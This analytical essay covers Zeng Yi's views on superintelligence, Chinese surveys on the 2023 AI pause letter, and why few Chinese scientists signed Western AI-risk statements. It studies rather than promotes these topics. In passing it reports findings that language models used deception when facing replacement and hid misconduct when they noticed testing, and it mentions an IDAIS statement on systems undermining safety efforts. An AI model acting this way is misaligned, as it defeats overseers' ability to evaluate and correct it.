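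Zeng cited new evidence, which the English excerpts omit. He said studies had found that leading language models used deception when they faced replacement and hid misconduct when they noticed that someone was testing them. He asked what superintelligence would do if today's models do this. He also warned that the internet is full of records of bad human behaviour, that superintelligence would inevitably learn from them, and that its abilities could turn even a small mismatch with human values into a catastrophe.

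Zeng also had doubts about current methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. He said that this would very likely fail for superintelligence. He didn't explain why, but one reason follows from his evidence about testing. If a model can detect when people are rating it, good ratings show that it can give the answers people prefer, but not that it will do so when nobody is rating it.

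Zeng wanted safety to be a "first principle" of superintelligence, built into it like a gene that nobody can delete. He also called for an effective international body and a slightly slower pace of development. This was, if anything, a smaller request than in 2023, when he had called a six-month pause necessary, even though he now described a greater danger.

His definition of superintelligence had also become more demanding. The superintelligence statement defines it purely by what it can do, but Zeng added that people regard it as something close to a living being and that it would develop its own consciousness. This weakens his case, because a reader who thinks no computer will ever be conscious can now dismiss the whole worry. His 2023 argument was not open to that objection, since it held that a system with no self and no understanding could still contribute to extinction.

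He returned to the older argument on 4 July 2026 at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. 观察者网 reported him saying that the risk of extinction is always present because people have found no way, in the short term, to stop AI exploiting human weakness. This is almost word for word what he had told the Security Council three years earlier. He again insisted that people must keep control of AI and make their own decisions. He added that loss of control begins when people want to give up their responsibility, and that it could start with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

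In one remark, Zeng went further than he had in 2023. He said that nobody can ever build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe, whatever the method, and so people should never use AI to help them make decisions. Taken literally, that conclusion contradicts the Wenhui Bao interview, in which he accepted AI assisting human decisions as long as it didn't replace them. It also contradicts the rest of his speech, in which he still described AI as a tool for assisting people. He probably meant that nobody should let AI make the decision.

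Zeng's published remarks don't include a proof that complete safety is impossible, but the general claim is hard to dispute, since no bridge or aircraft is completely safe either. People accept the small risk of a bridge collapsing because a collapse wouldn't cause human extinction. With superintelligence, it matters a great deal how much safety is required. If "safely and controllably", the condition in the superintelligence statement, means complete safety, then by Zeng's reasoning the prohibition should be permanent, which is far more than slowing down slightly.

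Zeng had used a lower standard in April, on the panel with Bernie Sanders, where MIRI quotes him as saying "safe enough not to bring catastrophic risk". This standard is more useful because future research could in principle meet it. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, describes him joining the panel by video alongside the policy scholar Xue Lan, with Max Tegmark among the American speakers.

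### Morality that nobody installs

Zeng's hope that AI will become moral by itself is the most ambitious part of his position and the easiest to attack. He told the People's Daily that the safer ideal is a superintelligence that develops its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism rather than relying only on values people have put into it. He thinks obeying ethical rules isn't enough, because risk is lowest when AI actually has morality. He offers this as a way to minimise danger, which is consistent with his claim that no AI is completely safe.

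The hope comes from his diagnosis of current AI. If a model can't feel empathy because it has no self, then the obvious plan is to build one that has a self, can distinguish itself from others, and learns to care about them. His group has worked on parts of this for years. The references in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) include its work on a model of empathy for a rescue task, and on a brain-inspired network that models other agents' minds to reduce their safety risks. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call the larger ambition "super co-alignment" because, as the title suggests, people and AI are to adjust to each other. Success at a rescue task is little evidence that this approach could produce a superintelligence that protects humanity.

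A more basic difficulty is that an empathetic AI may not be safe. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) defines an empathetic agent as one that models the mental states of others as well as the objects around it. Such an agent would be curious about people and would ask them questions to reduce its uncertainty. But it could use the answers to cooperate or to compete, depending on its goals, and the paper warns that empathy alone "does not guarantee benevolence or safety". This is a problem for Zeng because an AI that understands people's minds better is also better equipped to exploit their weaknesses, which is how he thinks AI could cause extinction in the short term. He can reply that his group also works on affective empathy, which means sharing another's feelings and not just knowing about them. The difference is real in humans, but nobody knows whether it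 would survive in a machine that becomes much cleverer than the people who built it.

Giving superintelligence a reason to protect people, which Zeng thinks may take decades, would still leave open what protecting them involves. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reverses the ant comparison and asks how humans could have served ants in a way that the ants would count as a success. He works through imaginary memoirs by humans who are aligned with ants in various ways, and finds no completely satisfactory answer. For example, it's unclear whether someone devoted to one colony should help it destroy the colony next door.

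A truly moral machine might also interfere in people's lives. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, Price and Vold agree with Zeng that, for safety's sake, the machines should be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, but they ask whether such machines would end up policing human values at the expense of people's autonomy. Zeng's own example illustrates the problem, since a superintelligence that cares about weaker species would object to much of how people treat animals and might act on those objections. He could answer that this is why he wants people to change first.

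Others would rather not take this risk. In Business & Finance's *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that people must stay unequivocally in control, and that systems able to endlessly "adapt their own purposes" must be avoided at all costs. An AI that generates its own morality sounds very much like such a system. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, has speculated that full alignment with humans would require self-awareness, but he considers this unnecessary because machine intelligence needn't resemble human intelligence. Zeng disagrees with both because he predicts that superintelligence may become self-aware whether or not anyone wants it to, in which case external rules won't control it. If that prediction is wrong, trying to build a machine with a self adds an avoidable danger.

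Zeng wants safety to be a gene that the model can't violate, but he also wants the model to arrive at morality by itself, and nobody can guarantee in advance what a model that reasons for itself will conclude. People also couldn't easily tell whether it had become moral, since a model that hides its misconduct during tests could presumably pass a test of altruism too. In a quotation for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international limits on AI, Zeng asks both humans and AI for "unity of knowing and acting", a phrase from Confucian philosophy. The deceptive models lack this unity, but the phrase doesn't offer a way to detect that.

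Zeng doesn't rely on moral AI alone, which is his best answer to the critics. In the red-lines paper, he and his colleagues distinguish "constructive" thinking, based on trust that AI can learn to share human values, from "preventive" thinking, based on distrust and firm limits. They want both, with red lines meant as an external fail-safe that prevents catastrophe even if the AI's inner morality breaks down.

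Someone has to enforce the red lines, and Zeng told the People's Daily that people would struggle to understand a superintelligence and struggle even more to control it. A fail-safe of this kind is most reliable while the systems are still weak enough for people to control. A limit on what people may build avoids this problem because only the builders have to obey it. But the red-lines paper repeats, without disputing it, the view that proposals to give up a technology are "historically unfeasible", and one of its hypothetical examples is a world that halts AI and then collapses for lack of it.

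## What people in China thought of a pause

Zeng also surveyed other people in China about the pause, using an anonymous online questionnaire from two groups he runs, the Center for Long-term AI (CLAI) and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance (CAIEG), which is part of the Institute of Automation. Six days after the letter became widely known, 566 people had filled it in. A third of them wanted some kind of pause, a much larger minority than the handful of known Chinese signatures would suggest.

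### The April 2023 survey

The main question was whether respondents supported the pause. The percentages below come from CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), and the numbers of people were calculated from those percentages and the total of 566 respondents.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% | 155 |
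| Supports a six-month pause on all large-model research | 5.65% | 32 |
| Does not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Does not believe a pause would work | 29.51% | 167 |
| Not explained | 6.88% | 39 |

The four published answers add up to 93.12 per cent. Zeng and his three co-authors don't account for the other 39 people, who may have skipped the question or picked an option such as "not sure". That group is larger than the gap between the supporters and the opponents.

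The paper puts that gap at 33.04 per cent in favour and 30.57 per cent against. These figures combine both answers in favour but include only one of the two against, leaving out people who thought a pause wouldn't work. Such people may well sympathise with the letter, but are unlikely to sign it. If they are counted with the opponents, 340 of the 566, or 60 per cent, did not back a pause.

The paper also uses 45.71 per cent in two incompatible ways, first as the share of opponents who worked on large AI models, and later as the share of large-model workers who were opponents. Only the second fits the numbers, because no whole number out of the 173 opponents comes to 45.71 per cent, but 32 out of 70 does. The paper also reports that 81.43 per cent of large-model workers supported mandatory rules, which is 57 out of 70. If there were 70 of these workers, the 32 who were opponents made up fewer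 than one in five of all opponents. A reader who believed the first version would think that nearly half the opponents had their own work at stake.

On the same assumption, large-model workers were still more likely than other respondents to oppose a pause (46 per cent compared with 28 per cent). But about a quarter of them supported the pause that the letter asked for, not far below the figure for the whole sample.

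The finer breakdowns are less reliable. Psychologists and cognitive scientists were the most worried about AI's effect on society, with 23.52 per cent expecting it to be negative, but that could be four people out of seventeen. One remark about competition between nations reportedly came from 0.15 per cent of participants, which is less than one person. These look like hasty mistakes, and they don't change the main result.

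Respondents could also give reasons. Supporters of a pause worried that nobody can see how large models reach their answers, that people might lose control of them or misuse them, and that regulators couldn't keep up. Some feared unemployment, enslavement or the end of the world. Opponents and doubters argued that the benefits outweigh the harms, that society can deal with problems without stopping, or that nobody would really stop. One called the appeal for a pause "just a show". Others thought large models were overrated and that the state shouldn't favour them in its funding. The paper doesn't report how many people gave each reason, so it doesn't show how common the fear of extinction was.

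Respondents agreed much more widely on rules than on a pause. When asked whether an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large model used in social services, 90.81 per cent said yes, including 82.66 per cent of those who opposed the pause. Most opponents of the pause therefore still wanted some limits. CLAI and CAIEG conclude that respondents see such a framework as the key to solving the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because safety rules are easy to support in general and the question did not specify what the framework would require, who would write it or what it would cost.

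Optimism about AI didn't rule out support for a pause either. Large models were expected to have a positive effect on society by 86.04 per cent of respondents, all but 79 people. Since 187 people wanted one kind of pause or the other, at least 108 of them expected a positive effect. They presumably thought the technology was developing too quickly.

The 566 respondents hardly represent China. They came from most provinces, but they chose to take part, and 92 per cent had heard of giant AI models before they saw the questionnaire. The authors don't explain how they found participants. If the link spread through Zeng's own contacts, it reached unusually many people who already cared about AI ethics, and support for a pause across China was probably lower than the survey found.

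Zeng ran the survey and had signed the letter himself, so he had an interest in finding that his colleagues agreed with him. The lopsided comparison of supporters and opponents also made his side look stronger. But he published a result in which most respondents did not back the pause he had just signed up to, and I would expect a survey designed to vindicate him to have found more support for it.

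### What the companies said

Chinese technology executives were more negative in public than the respondents were in private. The most widely quoted was Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, who responded on Weibo on 30 March 2023. Liu (2023) reported in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* that Zhou considered not developing such models the biggest risk to security. Zhou wrote that Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4 and that it was therefore too early to worry about the dangers.

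Zhou was more worried than this suggests. In *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*, Jiang quotes another part of the same post, in which Zhou predicted that some version between GPT-6 and GPT-8 would develop consciousness and might "even evolve into a new species". Five weeks earlier, according to Shi (2023) in *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years*, he thought ChatGPT was likely to become self-aware and threaten the human race within two or three years. If he meant it, the danger would arrive at about the time Chinese companies caught up with GPT-4, so their being behind was a poor reason to put off worrying.

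His business interests may explain some of this. The day before his post, he had demonstrated 360's language model at a conference, according to Pandaily's *Qihoo 360 Founder Demonstrates Self-developed AI Language Model*. Dramatic predictions about AI and calls to build more of it both helped 360, a security company, sell its new model.

China Daily (2023) reported that "leading Chinese tech companies" did not want a pause or slowdown. The article gives limited evidence for this, with remarks from only three people at companies, one of whom was Zhou. Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the speech-technology company iFlytek, rejected a pause outright at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the island of Hainan. She argued that nobody can stop or reverse a technology once it has advanced, though she also wanted more work on safe and controllable AI. Shen Dou, an executive vice-president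 of Baidu, which had just launched a competitor to ChatGPT, urged Chinese companies to act quickly and not think too much, but he didn't mention the letter in the remarks that the newspaper reported. The economist Justin Yifu Lin of Peking University also told people to embrace the change and stop worrying, but he did not speak for a company.

People without an AI model to sell also opposed the letter. In Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023), the physicist Jin Xianmin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argued that human civilisation should be able to move forward.

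The executives' hostility is a little surprising, since in practice the letter required nothing of them. Zhou wrote that a pause would not hold China back. Perhaps they worried that investors or regulators at home would take up the idea and apply it to models of any size. They may also just have disliked it. Employees who considered signing knew what the head of their company had said in public, and this could have deterred even those who agreed with the letter.

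### Students a year later

A larger survey followed in April 2024. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities, through online forums open only to current students. Of these students, 35.16 per cent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large-scale AI systems, 43.29 per cent opposed it, and the rest were neutral or unsure.

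Support was close to the 33 per cent in Zeng's survey, even though the samples and questions were different. The students were asked about large systems in general, not only those above GPT-4, and they had no option to say that a pause wouldn't work. Some of those who disagreed might have chosen that answer in 2023. Both surveys are weak, but together they suggest that about a third of educated, online Chinese people would have accepted a pause.

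Americans were keener on a pause. Corvino and Li cite a YouGov poll in which 58 to 61 per cent supported one, depending on the wording, and a poll by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 51 per cent did. Both polls sampled American adults in 2023, so the comparison reflects differences in age, education and survey date as well as country.

The students were even less worried about extinction. Only 17.32 per cent agreed that AI could become a threat to the human race, and 63.71 per cent disagreed. They also ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and pandemics. Americans had put it last in a similar list, though, so the ranking isn't peculiar to China. When the students had to choose the AI risk that concerned them most, they chose existential risk second most often, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Many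 evidently thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely but serious.

These answers weren't fully anonymous, because students had to give their WeChat IDs to collect a payment of 3 to 20 yuan. Corvino and Li acknowledge that respondents in an authoritarian country may give answers they think are acceptable. That is a bigger problem for the answers on government regulation, which 85.3 per cent supported, than for those on a pause. In April 2024 there was no obviously correct political answer about a six-month halt, and more than a third of the students were willing to support it.

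### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Newer polls have much larger samples but vaguer questions. In a 47-country survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 69 per cent of respondents in China said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States (Wang, 2026, *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*). An essay in the magazine Asterisk cites a wider gap from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 per cent in China and under 45 per cent in the United States considered AI more beneficial than harmful.

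Neither question was about slowing down AI, so these figures don't show that people in China opposed it. Respondents to Zeng's survey were as positive about AI as those in the Stanford figures, and a third of them still wanted a pause.

Wang, a human rights researcher, argues that this optimism should not be taken at face value, because the government censors criticism of AI that conflicts with its aims and has dismantled most of the independent groups that might organise opposition. Censors have removed articles warning that AI would lower the quality of creative work, for example. People probably answer pollsters honestly, but after years of reading little about what could go wrong. Asterisk also suggests that people who remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s may embrace AI because they are afraid of being left behind, which a survey would record as enthusiasm.

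Recent evidence of what Chinese AI researchers think comes mostly from statements by prominent people, which are a poor substitute for a survey. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Some of them now have official standing. MIRI links Zeng, Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan to the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes elsewhere. All three have spoken of deadly risks from superhuman AI.

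Others of similar rank reject a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, speakers discussed calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow the most advanced AI. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thinks evidence and markets should set the pace of AI rather than powerful people with vested interests. Xue, who chaired the session, was more cautious and warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

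Gao and Gong both wanted some limits. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals, which covers much of what people fear about superintelligence. Gong asked for compulsory reporting of AI incidents and pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation. Their position is close to that of the opponents of a pause in Zeng's survey, most of whom accepted mandatory rules.

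Distrust of the people asking for a slowdown has become more prominent since 2023. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on leading labs to slow down in a published essay. Chinese analysts interviewed for Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) saw this as an attempt by the front-runners to turn a temporary lead into permanent rules. The newspaper is state-run and chose whom to interview, so their agreement means little. But their suspicion had a basis, because Amodei also asked Washington in the essay not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A Chinese scientist could reject his proposal and still support a pause that treated both countries alike. The 2023 pause letter didn't ask for limits on sales to China, so the reactions of 2026 are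 weak evidence of why people didn't sign it.

### How much of the gap opinion explains

Chinese respondents were less worried about AI than Americans and less willing to pause it, so some shortage of Chinese signatures should be expected. In the YouGov poll, 44 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction, about two and a half times the share of Chinese students who saw a threat to the human race. The extinction statement's launch list had three scientists from mainland China. If between a tenth and a fifth of the world's AI researchers work there, the list should have had sixteen to thirty-two, or roughly six to thirteen if concern among AI scientists in the two countries differs by the same factor as in the surveys.

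On these assumptions, opinion accounts for well over half of the gap, but the actual number is still only a quarter to a half of what opinion predicts. The assumptions are shaky because the two polls used different wording, and students and ordinary adults don't represent AI scientists well. The calculation probably overstates the effect of opinion, because only a minority of researchers elsewhere worry about extinction either. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, in a survey that wasn't specific to China. Hundreds of people still signed, since a willing minority is enough to produce a list of signatures.

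A minority in China supported the pause. Zeng's questionnaire found 155 people who supported exactly what the pause letter asked for, about seventeen of whom seem to have worked on large models. Only seven of the letter's signatories in mainland China and Hong Kong are known by name. The full list must contain more, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but it was also much easier to tick a box on an anonymous Chinese form than to put a name and an employer on an American website. None of these surveys asked about a prohibition, so even a rough estimate of support for the superintelligence statement is impossible.

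## Why so few Chinese scientists signed

No published study seems to have asked Chinese scientists why they did not sign the three statements. The explanations come from outside observers or from people who inferred reasons from the lists of signatories. These explanations can still be tested, because Chinese scientists have signed several other statements about severe AI risks since 2023 and made up about half of the signatories on some of them.

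The comparison suggests more than one cause. The Western campaigns had little contact with scientists in China outside a small circle, mostly in Beijing and Shanghai. Within that circle, people were more willing to sign when Chinese institutions had helped produce the text or Chinese officials had welcomed it.

### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is that the campaigns ran in English and spread through Western networks, so most Chinese scientists may never have been invited to sign. If this were the only reason, Chinese scientists who knew the organisers would sign about as often as their Western colleagues. A letter on a less alarming subject, spread through the same networks, would also attract few Chinese names.

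Chinese scientists may also disagree with the statements. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times, Lily Kuo writes that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and rounding up the people responsible. She reports that warnings of doom strike many in China as remote and Western.

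Thompson (2026) put similar questions to a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told him that Americans judge every AI development by whether it brings AGI closer, whereas China's leaders look at new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". Thompson also quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to come through robots learning from the physical world rather than through software suddenly improving itself. Scientists who expect slow progress have less reason to sign an urgent statement.

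Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics partly dissents. He thinks Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe, but that they expect to piggyback on American safety work. That expectation could be a reason not to sign.

If so few Chinese scientists signed because they disagreed with the statements, we would expect them to sign statements about criminals misusing AI and avoid any that mention extinction or loss of control. Sheehan was talking about political leaders and Kuo about opinion in China generally, so neither offers direct evidence about AI scientists.

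Another possible reason is the suspicion that a pause helps whoever is ahead. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) compares AI with climate change. China resisted binding limits on emissions for years because it feared they would slow its growth, and some Chinese commentators called climate policy a Western "low-carbon conspiracy". Chan dates China's change of position to the mid-2000s, when a four-year study by twelve government agencies found that climate change was already threatening the country's food supply. On this account, scientists would avoid statements that ask for a halt but would not object to one that only ranks the risk.

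Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers must see AI safety as a domestic priority, not a foreign demand. Extending this to scientists is an inference, but if they feel the same way, they will prefer statements they helped write, and may even sign a joint text that goes further than a Western one they ignored.

The last explanation is political caution. In a Financial Times column of November 2026, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America writes that party control and censorship are central to how China regulates AI, though she also insists that views on AI within China vary. She doesn't mention the three statements, so this explanation too is an inference. If it is right, scientists will sign where someone in authority has signalled approval, and junior people will be more careful than senior ones.

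### Five meetings, five joint statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) provide the best test. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum runs the series. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

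| Meeting | Date | Signatories | From mainland China | Zeng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | 19 | 4 | Signed |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | 24 | 13 | Signed |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | 31 | 11 | Signed |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | 32 | 15 | Not on the list |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Not established | At least 2 | Not established |

The first four counts come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and are based on where people worked. The Venice count could be twelve, because IDAIS elsewhere marks Ya-Qin Zhang as a Venice signatory. The Oxford dates come from ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), since the organisers' site gives only the statement's publication date.

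Twenty-five people from mainland China signed at least one of the first four statements, compared with about fifteen who are known by name to have signed any of the three Western ones.

At each meeting the participants discuss the risks for a day or more and then agree on a text, which the organisers publish in English and Chinese. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an account from Ya-Qin Zhang's institute, reports that the participants in London drafted and signed their statement within three days. The statement is long and its recommendations are detailed, so the organisers presumably prepared a draft beforehand. Participants could still object to a sentence before signing, unlike most signatories of the pause letter.

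Attending a meeting doesn't oblige anyone to sign its statement. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the 2025 meeting that his laboratory co-hosted, but his name isn't on the list of signatories.

The early statements are blunt about severe risk. The Oxford text, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), states that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version is stronger, with *jiang* (将), "will", in place of "may". This could be a loose translation, but if the Chinese signatories had wanted to play down extinction at home, they would have done it in the Chinese text.

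The Oxford group also asked governments to register models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed agreed red lines. They wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but they did not ask for a pause.

The participants in Beijing wrote of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. They also proposed the red lines that Zeng later criticised as too ad hoc. The Chinese signatories included Huang Tiejun, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research Li Hang, and former vice-minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying.

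The Venice text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, names loss of human control and malicious use as dangers. It says that many experts expect AI to match and then surpass human intelligence "imminently". Eleven people from mainland China signed it, including Tang Jie, then Zhipu's chief scientist.

The Shanghai meeting dealt with AI systems that deceive people and might escape their control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on that month's World AI Conference, points out a change of tense. Earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, while the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their makers' safety efforts. (Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, was one of them.)

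In London the subject changed to misuse. The signatories warned that within a year people with few resources would have some of the hacking abilities of a state, and that AI might soon help many more people attempt biological attacks. They mentioned loss of control only as one of the further risks and did not mention extinction. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among the signatories, but not Zeng.

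Zeng is missing from the Shanghai list, but he had not stopped signing international statements. He signed another, on red lines, two months later. Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan, who had signed in Beijing as leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, are also missing from the list. Two Shanghai institutions co-hosted the meeting, and five of the fifteen mainland signatories held posts at one or the other, so the hosts probably filled many of the places with their own people.

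### Scientists who were within reach

The thirteen people from mainland China who signed in Beijing all put their names to a text that used the word "existential". The extinction statement had by then been international news for ten months, and anyone could still apply to sign it. Some of its best-known signatories were at the Beijing meeting. Seven months later, in October 2024, only two of the thirteen, Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang, were listed as signatories of the extinction statement, and both had signed it before the dialogues began.

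Limited reach can't explain why the other eleven didn't sign the extinction statement. They knew people who had signed it, they had just approved a long English document, and signing it would have meant accepting much less than they already had. Of the eleven Beijing signatories from outside mainland China, at least four (Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Dawn Song) had also signed the extinction statement.

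Some of this may simply be because people rarely sign a statement that is already months old, and because someone who has just signed a detailed text may see no point in signing a vaguer one. But hundreds of people joined the extinction statement after its launch, so late signing wasn't unusual.

The superintelligence statement is better evidence of what personal contact can do. Its three known signatories from mainland China, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhang Peng, had all signed an IDAIS text first. Max Tegmark, whose institute sponsored the statement, had signed one alongside Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang in Shanghai three months earlier. It's reasonable to infer that the dialogues helped him get their signatures. But thirteen other people from mainland China also signed in Shanghai, and none of them is known to have signed the superintelligence statement.

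For scientists outside these meetings, a good explanation is still that the statements didn't reach them. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, published in October 2026, asks developers to contain AI models capable of hacking, if necessary by cutting them off from the internet. It doesn't mention extinction or ask for a pause, and 420 scientists signed it. Among roughly the first 110 signatories in alphabetical order, only Duan Haixin of Tsinghua works in China. Common surnames such as Li, Wang and Zhang come later in the alphabet, so China's share of the whole list is probably higher. Still, in that part of the list, this technical letter did no better at attracting scientists in China than the extinction statement did, which suggests that much of the shortage of Chinese signatures has nothing to do with extinction.

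Language explains less of the reluctance to sign than it seems to. The people who backed the six-month pause in Zeng's Chinese questionnaire knew what the letter asked for. If most of them still didn't sign, they needed more than a translation, perhaps a request from a colleague or some assurance that signing wouldn't harm them.

### Extinction, misuse and pauses

The joint statements make it unlikely that leading Chinese AI scientists find extinction too remote to mention. The Shanghai statement, on loss of control, had more mainland signatories than any of the previous three. Comparing it with Venice or Oxford isn't fair, because Chinese scientists can more easily attend a meeting in China. Beijing is a fairer comparison because it was also in China, and the Shanghai signatories described the danger as more immediate.

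AI systems had become good at hacking, which the signatories called an imminent threat. This is a more likely reason for the change of subject in London than a concession to Chinese priorities.

Few new Chinese names seem to appear on statements about misuse either. The Chinese signatories of the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, include Yao, Zeng, Tse and Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University. Of these, only Zhang Weiwen, a biosafety specialist, is new. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If many Chinese scientists feared misuse but few feared extinction, there should be a second, larger group who sign only the statements about misuse, and so far there is little sign of one.

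None of this shows that most Chinese AI scientists fear extinction. IDAIS invites people who are already interested in severe risks, and its Chinese participants are no more typical of Chinese AI researchers than Bengio and Russell are of Western ones. Surveys of Chinese students and the public found less concern than in the United States, and the same may well be true of scientists. Disagreement is probably why many ordinary researchers didn't sign, but it can't explain why Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Li Hang didn't sign the extinction statement, given what they signed in Beijing.

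The extinction statement doesn't call for a pause, yet very few people in mainland China signed it. Fear that a pause would keep American companies ahead therefore can't explain why the others didn't sign.

The Chinese participants in the dialogues do not object to limits in general either. In London, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang agreed that governments and developers should set thresholds for dangerous hacking abilities at which a model must be tested and its release delayed. They supported doing this under a legal agreement, not just a voluntary promise. The statement singles out open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled after release. Several leading Chinese companies release their models this way, so the proposal would restrict them too.

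These limits would apply to both countries at once, and the London text gives the United States and China a special responsibility for coordinating them. The pause letter also called on all key actors to stop, but it came from an American institute and said little about how China would take part. Some of the reluctance to sign that letter and the superintelligence statement may therefore come from suspicion about who sets the terms, rather than about limits as such.

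### Who wrote it, and who approved

The remaining explanations are shared authorship and political caution. The dialogues don't show which mattered more, because the joint statements had both Chinese authors and official goodwill. The day after the Beijing participants agreed on their red lines, they presented them to senior Chinese officials. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The organisers had good reason to describe the meeting favourably, but it did take place, and a professor who signed that week could be fairly sure that signing would not surprise anyone in authority.

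The Shanghai meeting had even stronger official connections. It took place just before the World AI Conference, which Premier Li Qiang opened, and around the same time Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a Politburo member. Two signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank that helps write China's AI standards. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists Hu as a contributor. People in such jobs would be unlikely to sign a warning about AI escaping human control if they thought their employer would object.

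The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign from September 2025, helps separate the two explanations. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society led it, with an organiser from Russell's centre at Berkeley, so no Chinese institution was in charge. Like the Western statements, it reached most signatories as a finished text.

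Nine well-known people from mainland China signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The campaign's *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* lists Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Zeng near the top, and its *Individual Signatories* adds Tang Jie, Huang Tiejun, Xianyuan Zhan, Tse and Liang Zheng, vice-dean of a Tsinghua institute for AI governance. The campaign counts more than 300 prominent signatories, so the nine are just under 3 per cent of them, about twice mainland China's share of the extinction statement's signatories. Further down the list are a professor at Guangzhou University, a teacher at Guizhou Normal University and the founder of a Beijing law firm.

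Chinese institutions also signed, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Z.ai, and Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. On the extinction statement, by contrast, an individual's signature did not imply that their institution had signed.

So Chinese scientists don't insist on helping to write a text before signing it. The campaign did mention that top scientists from the United States and China had already asked for red lines. Several of these nine people had done so, and they may have felt that the idea was partly theirs. The text was also easy to support because it left the choice of red lines to governments and didn't ask for a pause or for a ban on superintelligence.

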